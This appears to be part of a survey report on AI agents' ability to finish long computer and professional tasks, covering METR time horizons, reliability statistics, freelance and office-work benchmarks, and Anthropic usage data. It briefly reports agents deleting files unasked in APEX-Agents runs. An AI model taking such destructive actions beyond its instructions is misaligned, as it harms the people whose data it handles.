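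A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because it can be split among many workers.

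METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
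| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

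The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

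A task's difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

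A bigger objection is that the tasks leave out much of what real work involves. Most are programming or related work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR largely accepts the point about realism and expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

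Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents have far shorter horizons on real work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some support. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. GPT-5 had a horizon in that range on METR's tasks more than a year earlier. But part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes testers who are new to the project, and they may need a whole day for something an employee does in three hours. Naam has a good case that METR's hours aren't equivalent to hours of an employee's work, but the comparison can't show how much weaker agents are at real work.

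### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's data fit something very like the pⁿ model, with human minutes in place of steps. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. The 50% horizon h then acts as a half-life:

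P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the half-life, it is

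P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ).

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. k was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6. For the human testers it was about 0.37. A better fit alone wouldn't have shown that the hazard falls, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table applies these values to an agent with GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and to a person with the same horizon.

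| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 83% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| 24 hours | Under 0.1% | 6% | 19% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. Opus 4.7's results on the two OSWorld tests differed from the simple model's predictions in the same direction.

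OpenAI's figures allow another check, on real work that Hamilton's analysis did not include. They cover tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, so the longer tasks should take about twice as long as the shorter ones. With a constant hazard, the success rate on the longer tasks would be the square of the rate on the shorter tasks. With k = 0.6, it would be the shorter tasks' rate raised to the power 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

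| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hours | Predicted for 4–8 hours, constant hazard | Predicted for 4–8 hours, k = 0.6 | Actual for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 31% | 35% |

The declining hazard is much closer both times. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, and the success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, so this supports a declining hazard but doesn't properly test it.

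A falling hazard can arise simply from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step in half its tasks and a 5% chance in the other half. About 41% of all runs fail within the first 30 steps, but only about 17% of the remaining runs fail in the next 30, because most runs on hard tasks have already failed and those left are mainly on easy ones.

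The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be nearly always right. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and there isn't enough data to tell which is correct. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve but calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could skew the results.

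### What four attempts reveal

If tasks really do fall into easy and hard ones, repeating them should show it. Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for work such as customer service, is the share it solves in all k. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

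pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds three times out of four has a pass@2 of 100%, because every pair of attempts includes a success, but a pass^2 of 50%, because only three of the six pairs contain no failure.

Fu and colleagues report both measures for MacAgentBench, the test of agents on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold solved 73.7% of tasks in one attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts should give

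at least one success: 1 − 0.263⁴ = 99.5%

four successes: 0.737⁴ = 29.5%.

The reported figures for the same model and scaffold were 85.2% and 58.6%. Both differ from the prediction as one would expect if the failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

The "four attempts" are probably four versions of each task, with different wording and details, rather than four runs of the same task. The percentages match whole numbers out of the 169 original tasks. If so, Claude solved all four versions of 99 tasks, some versions of 45 and none of 25. The 25 tasks it never solved accounted for 100 of its 178 failures.

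In the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts, nearly as many as Claude, but only 38.5% in all four. A user who can rerun a failed task might barely notice the difference between the two models, but Claude would be a much safer choice for someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

Similarly, when METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

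Failures also cluster in the same attempts. MacAgentBench divides its multi-application tasks into an average of 4.1 checkpoints, and Claude passed 75% of these checkpoints in OpenClaw. If the checkpoint results were independent of each other, Claude would complete about 31% of the tasks (0.75^4.1), but it completed 63.6%.

Long tasks are harder for two reasons. They give an agent more chances to make random mistakes, which it may avoid on another attempt. They are also more likely to include something the agent can't do at all, such as operating an unfamiliar menu, and trying again won't help much with that.

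### How one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn.

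Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested this way, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. It answered without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy fell as the turns went on, but a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would have produced the same result.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they made every past answer correct, any remaining decline had to come from the length of the context. Smaller models still got worse by turn 100, but models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, the models got turn 100 wrong more often as the record contained more errors, and this included the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with another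 error.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over plausible continuations, or because the record didn't include their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh.

Current agents generally reason before they act, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models of 2025, though it hasn't necessarily disappeared. Sinha and colleagues also looked at labelled failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating an earlier mistake until they failed. These judgments were subjective, and an agent can also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach.

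The growing error rate within a run and the falling hazard in METR's data could both be real. Sinha and colleagues followed one kind of task from turn to turn, whereas Hamilton compared tasks of different lengths. An agent could become more error-prone during each run while the mix of easy and hard tasks still made the overall hazard fall.

### Forgetting, guessing and checking

Keeping a running total is an easy test of memory, because the model needs only the latest total and the dictionary. Office work often depends on older information, such as a spending limit in a message from an hour ago. Near-perfect accuracy at turn 100 of the addition task is therefore weak evidence that a model will apply that limit when it matters. OSWorld 2.0 attributes some failures to forgotten constraints, which suggests that models often fail to apply such limits.

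Longer jobs also tend to leave more details unspecified, so an agent can fail even if it makes no slips and forgets nothing. If a job has five unclear points, such as which of two clients named Martin should get the invoice, an agent that guesses right 80% of the time will get all five right in only 33% of runs. Checking its work won't help if the answers aren't in the files, but asking the user five short questions would. It is hard to say how often agents guess when they should ask, because only six of the OSWorld 2.0 jobs involve a question to the user.

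Telling a model to check its own work helps less than the repair figures at the start of this section might suggest. Sinha and colleagues had models check their running total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

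Taking a majority vote among several answers didn't help much either. With the same number of tokens, it improved Gemma 3's accuracy far less than step-by-step reasoning did. Limiting the context to the most recent turns worked better because it removed old mistakes, but an agent can't discard its history if it still needs a spending limit it was given an hour earlier.

A check is most useful when it doesn't have the same weaknesses as the work being checked. A model that misread a receipt may misread it again when it checks the claim. Similarly, the separate checker in *StateAct* often repeated the main agent's misreadings.

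### When software catches the mistakes

Agents now work for days at a time on large programs and formal proofs. This seems impossible under the simplest model, in which a single unrepaired mistake makes the whole run fail. At 99% accuracy per step and with no repairs, a run of 3,000 steps would succeed less than once in ten trillion attempts. To succeed half the time, the agent would have to repair about 98% of its mistakes.

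Such a repair rate is plausible in programming and formal mathematics because other software finds many of the mistakes. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An agent can therefore try something doubtful, read the error message and try again.

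Automatic checks also let an agent divide a long job into parts and redo only the parts that fail. Suppose a job has 300 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If nothing can be tested until the end, an attempt succeeds about 5% of the time, so the agent needs around 20 full attempts, or 6,000 steps. If a perfect check follows every 30 steps, each part takes about 1.35 attempts on average, and the whole job takes roughly 405 steps. This assumes that every part is within the agent's ability.

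A good checker also makes pass@k useful in practice, because it will find the one correct proof among four attempts. Without such a checker, as with market analyses, somebody has to work out which of the four is correct, and that may take as long as writing one.

Tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for, and a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Agents' success also varies across programming tasks. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

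METR's November 2026 update included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on both tasks depends on judgment as well as length, so the results don't show how much the lack of an automatic check mattered.

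Much office work can be checked only in part. An agent preparing an expense claim can run a script to confirm that the amounts match the receipts and add up to the total. If it also has to write to a colleague about a missing receipt, it can't use a script to check whether the message sounds like an accusation.

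## How much paid computer work can agents complete?

Paid work is ultimately judged by whether the person paying for it accepts it. A script can't determine that for a logo or a floor plan, and can only partly determine it for a legal memo. Several research groups have therefore given agents work that professionals do for a living and compared the results with a professional's. The best agents pass about 16% of the time on one of these tests and over 70% on another.

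### What would "any task done on a computer" mean?

Read literally, the phrase means every task that anyone does on a computer, done as well as a competent person in that field would do it. A single exception would refute the claim, and exceptions are still easy to find, so it is more useful to ask what share of the work agents can do. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, takes this approach by defining artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

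A share of what, though? The answer changes a good deal depending on whether one counts tasks, hours, money or whole jobs.

| Unit | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How many different requests an agent can handle | Size: renaming a file counts as much as designing a house |
| Hours | How much working time an agent could take over | The time people spend briefing the agent and checking its work |
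| Money | What clients would otherwise have paid | Unpaid work, and the fall in price once software can do the job |
| Whole jobs | Whether an employer could manage without the person | Help that changes a job without replacing anyone |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 freelance projects with a total price of $143,991. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633 because a few projects were very large. An agent that could complete only the cheaper half of the projects would earn at most 16% of the money, and one that could complete only the shorter half would save at most 20% of the hours.

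Real agents showed a similar pattern. Manus, a commercial agent, did best in the first round of tests, completing 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

Whole jobs are harder to measure, since much of a job isn't a task with a finished product. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers on how they spend their working time. Core activities took up 47% of it, and the rest went on learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. An agent that did all the core work would therefore cover less than half of their working time, although plenty of administration and communication also happens on a computer.

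None of the four units measures responsibility well. A lawyer who approves a contract is accountable for any mistakes in it, and the client is partly paying for that accountability. Tacit knowledge is another problem. A shop's bookkeeper may know that one supplier always sends its invoice twice, even though nobody has written this down. Test designers have to put such knowledge in the instructions or choose tasks that don't need it. Mazeika and colleagues had each professional supply the instructions and files for their own project, then checked that an agent would need nothing else.

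### Testing agents on 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Its developers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, including some from other sources. The projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, games, music and data analysis, and the largest took 450 hours or cost $22,500.

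The benchmark excludes work that involves dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes content writing, because models could already do many of those projects and including them wouldn't have provided much information. The automation rate is therefore lower than it would be on a random sample of freelance work.

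Three evaluators independently compare the agent's files with the professional's for each project. The agent's version passes if a majority decide that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the instructions at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

One project asked for two Halloween advertisements for Facebook featuring the client's food photos, a 20% discount and a coupon code. Manus produced them with an image generator, and the evaluators accepted them.

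In one failed project, a client wanted a new version of their engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one, shown in a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's attempt as much better than those of earlier models. But the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a client wouldn't have accepted the ring as finished work.

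In the first results, from October 2025, most of the agents' submissions failed in more basic ways. About 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or unusable files, and some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores then rose quickly, as Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, shows:

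| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Manus, first version tested | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some reports give a slightly different figure for Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a rise from 2.5% to 16.1% by July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 16.1% figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240.

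Better models probably explain only part of the rise, because the setup the agents worked in also improved. In 2025, the standard session for agents using Scale AI's desktop setup lasted an hour, and the average submission cost $2.34 to generate. In 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, which the Center for AI Safety attributes to the model's higher price per token. It ran in the same scaffold as Opus 4.8, so the near doubling between those two is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

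The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so 15.8% is probably too low for the agents of December 2026. *DAYJOB* (2026), an October paper on a test of healthcare and finance work, still gives an older figure of 2.5% as the best automation rate.

The human judgments may also contain errors. In 2025, the researchers rechecked every success, then reviewed 50 comparisons for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. They found none, but a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at the time.

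### Why did AI judges pass so much bad work?

Paying people to examine every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace them. The judge opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the pass threshold until the judge's results for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

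| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed GPT-5.5's projects at nearly three times the rate that people accepted them, so at least about 65% of the projects it passed were ones that people rejected.

GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the model in 3D software and look at it from several angles to notice these flaws. Agents are still poor at using such software, so the AI judge had much the same weakness as the agent it was judging.

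The way the developers set the threshold may have hidden the problem. Nearly all the earlier models' work was bad, so a judge could match the human pass rate without being good at telling acceptable work from work that only looks acceptable. Newer models produce much more work that only looks acceptable. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track which models are improving.

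AI judges do much better when experts have broken the work down into simple statements. Vidgen and colleagues had a model check answers against short pass-or-fail criteria, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 judgments. Most of those answers were text. Mazeika and colleagues also tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

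### Why do models do so much better on GDPval?

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on real work products. Other experts compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as the experts, at less than 1% of the cost.

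The same two models have also taken the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test of office work by Vidgen and colleagues:

| Model | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 23.0% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 could apparently do most professional work or almost none of it, depending on the test, probably mainly because the tests cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier tests, including GDPval, concentrate on software, research and writing, whereas freelancers also do a lot of design, video, audio and engineering. GDPval also favours tasks that models do best, while the Remote Labor Index leaves out most writing because models can already do it.

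The files that agents must produce also differ. A GDPval task usually calls for a document or something similar, while the bathroom project called for floor plans, pictures, 3D models, and lighting and electrical plans that all had to describe the same apartment. About 15% of the agents' submissions in 2025 had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next.

How evaluators judge the work may also widen the gap. On GDPval, an expert can prefer a model's clear report to a person's muddled one even if the clear report contains an error that would have to be fixed before use. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators fail the agent's version for any flaw that makes it unusable, and the professional's version is generally one that a client has already paid for. The evaluators also know which version the agent made, so some could judge it more harshly. These differences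 in judging probably matter less than the kind of work, because both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's.

Supplied context doesn't explain why one score is so much higher, because agents get all the information they need in both tests, which makes both easier than a real job. Task length may not explain it either. The freelance projects take people more than twice as long as the tasks in the other test, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate didn't fall as the projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. METR found the opposite for programming tasks. On freelance work, current models can finish in minutes some projects that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but fail at quick ones like testing a game by playing it. There were so few successes to analyse that a modest effect of length could easily have gone unnoticed.

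OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, a harder, internal version of GDPval based on long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens.

### APEX-Agents: finding the answer in 166 files

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on another AI system, distinguishes GDPval, which emphasizes the quality of a finished product, from APEX-Agents, which requires long work across many files. To build APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days. The teams exchanged emails, did research and wrote reports, leaving an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only by using those files.

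One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places. The agent has to find the correct version of the share price in a valuation model and of the earnings in the annual accounts. Experts who hadn't written the tasks tried 96 of them and took an average of 1.37 hours on each.

To complete a task under the main score, an agent must meet every criterion, and there are about four per task. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest main score, 24.0%, and a partial score of 39.5%. The best results by profession were 27.3% in investment banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting.

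GPT-5.2 was inconsistent, completing 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 11.0% in all eight. Agents also deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts, although they were never asked to delete anything.

These results are nearly a year old, and later ones need careful interpretation. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) states that its scores on the test aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses a newer version of the software and the highest reasoning settings.

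### Agents' Last Exam: a strict score of 46% and a partial score of 77%

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han et al., June 2026) tests agents on long professional projects and scores them automatically. More than 250 experts contributed, many of them with projects that had taken them days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, and about nine tenths are kept private so that developers can't train on them. The agent works on a virtual machine with the software used in that field, and a script then compares its output with the expert's or checks it against fixed rules.

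Automatic scoring limits the test to tasks with a checkable result. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to copy an existing game, since a script can compare the maps and characters, but not a request to design a game with monsters, because nothing defines a correct result. The test therefore covers far more specialist software than GDPval, but it measures taste and originality less well than the Remote Labor Index. Scoring scripts can also be wrong, as Dong and colleagues found when they audited other tests.

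GPT-5.5 led the first leaderboard with a strict score of 24.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. It completed under 10% of the hardest group of tasks, and the average for all the systems tested on that group was below 1%.

Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, and its successor, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, give later results. The costs and times in the table are the published totals divided by the number of tasks.

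| Version | System | Strict, % | Partial, % | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 147 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2 | 63.2 | $9.12 | 75 |
| First, 147 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 59.3 | $7.48 | 60 |
| First, 147 tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 32.2 | 56.5 | $2.16 | 51 |
| v1.1, 122 tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9 | 77.4 | Not given | 77 |
| v1.1, 122 tasks | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 74.4 | Not given | 30 |
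| v1.1, 122 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 71.6 | Not given | 87 |
| v1.1, 122 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 | 73.1 | Not given | 39 |

The best strict score nearly doubled in about five months, but some of the increase came from the new version of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.4 points higher on v1.1 than on the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5.2 points higher. On the first version alone, the best strict score rose from 24.0% to 38.2%, which is still fast.

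As with OSWorld 2.0, companies and the press often quote the partial score without labeling it as partial. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 34.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but OpenAI listed its partial score of 59.3% when it launched the model, and Business Standard repeated that figure as the model's score on realistic office tasks.

OpenAI reports a further gain of 5.2 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, which also cost less than a third as much to run as GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) makes clear that this gain is again in partial credit. It would put the model at about 78% on v1.1. OpenAI also advertises a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, but Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine in which another model had stepped in.

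### AutomationBench

AutomationBench tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow rather than answer a question about it. OpenAI's table from September 2026 lists scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.4% for Claude Fable 5. The table doesn't label the scores as strict or partial.

The table lists OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 18.1%, but eChai Ventures' post about the launch, *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, lists it at 28.8%. So GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor was either 23 or 13 percentage points. According to the post, no earlier model had scored above 40%.

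A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, followed within weeks. At its medium reasoning setting, it scored 2.2 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 for about a third of the cost, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*.

### Which kinds of work can agents do?

In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded mostly at making images, editing audio, writing reports and coding interactive charts. They usually failed at animation, architecture and games. Agents do better with code and text because they can run a program or reread a report, but they have trouble inspecting a video or building design they have made. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work.

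Agents had mixed results on audio work. They could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment, create sound effects for a retro game and join a voice-over to its intro music, all of which software can do with a few commands. But voice-overs often sounded robotic, and in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed transcribing music among the jobs that models couldn't do.

Scores on more specialised tests vary widely. These are the best results that Snorkel AI listed in November 2026:

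| Kind of work | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific work from the command line | Terminal-Bench-Science | 68.1% |
| Software engineering from the command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% |
| Legal work | SnorkelLegal | 46.0% |
| Insurance underwriting | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | 30.5% |
| Manufacturing decisions | SnorkelManufacturing | 27.8% |
| Financial work | SnorkelFinance 2.0 | 25.1% |
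| Managing sales and revenue records | SnorkelRevOps | 18.4% |
| Building financial models in spreadsheets | MBABench 2.0 | 15.8% |

The order fits the idea that agents are best at work they can do and check through commands. But it isn't a reliable ranking of professions, because the people who build a test choose how hard to make it. For example, the best score on SWE-bench CLI, another programming test, is only 16.6%. And a model that analyses a company's finances well can still fail MBABench because of one bad formula in a large workbook.

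Agents seem to be somewhat less accurate when they have to produce a file. In APEX-Agents, the three best models scored about 5 to 7 points lower on tasks that required creating or editing a document, spreadsheet or presentation than on tasks that needed only a written answer.

Agents are improving quickly in some of their weak areas. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of reading printed string quartets, where 1 is a perfect copy, Astra scored 0.84 and its predecessor 0.19. High scores on these tests don't guarantee that a client would be happy with the work. Fable 5's ring had the right general shape, but its finish wasn't good enough.

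### What does an accepted project cost?

Failed attempts also cost money, so the price of one attempt understates the price of a finished project. In the first Remote Labor Index tests, attempting all 240 projects at the average of $2.34 each would have cost about $560. Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, which would have left a saving of about $1,160 before the cost of checking the work. At the evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes per project, one person would have needed about 46 hours to find those six among the 234 failures. The saving would have disappeared if that person earned more than about $25 an hour.

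With Fable 5's limit of $150 per project and a success rate of 15.8%, each accepted project would cost up to $950 in model fees, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. Actual spending was presumably lower, since most projects finished without reaching the limit. A client who could predict which projects the agent would get right would also pay far less, because they could send the rest straight to a freelancer.

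Model fees are falling quickly and vary widely between models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.47 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each cost over $23, although Astra had the highest score. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking, by contrast, to become slower as agents' work gets closer to acceptable. In 2025, evaluators could often reject a project within minutes because its flaws were obvious.

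## How are agents used at work, and what do forecasters expect?

Most of the evidence on how people use agents at work comes from the companies that sell them, because those companies hold the records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its programming agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each accounted for a few per cent at most.

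The sample counts calls rather than jobs, which inflates the share of coding because an agent that repeatedly edits files makes far more calls than one that books a restaurant.

### How long do agents work alone?

The median stretch of work in Claude Code, from the user's message until the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from just under 25 minutes the previous autumn. These long stretches then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

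By default, Claude Code requests approval for each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times switched to automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which lead to more interruptions.

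People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice of approaches (35%).

In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

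A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The work also changed over the seven months of the study:

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
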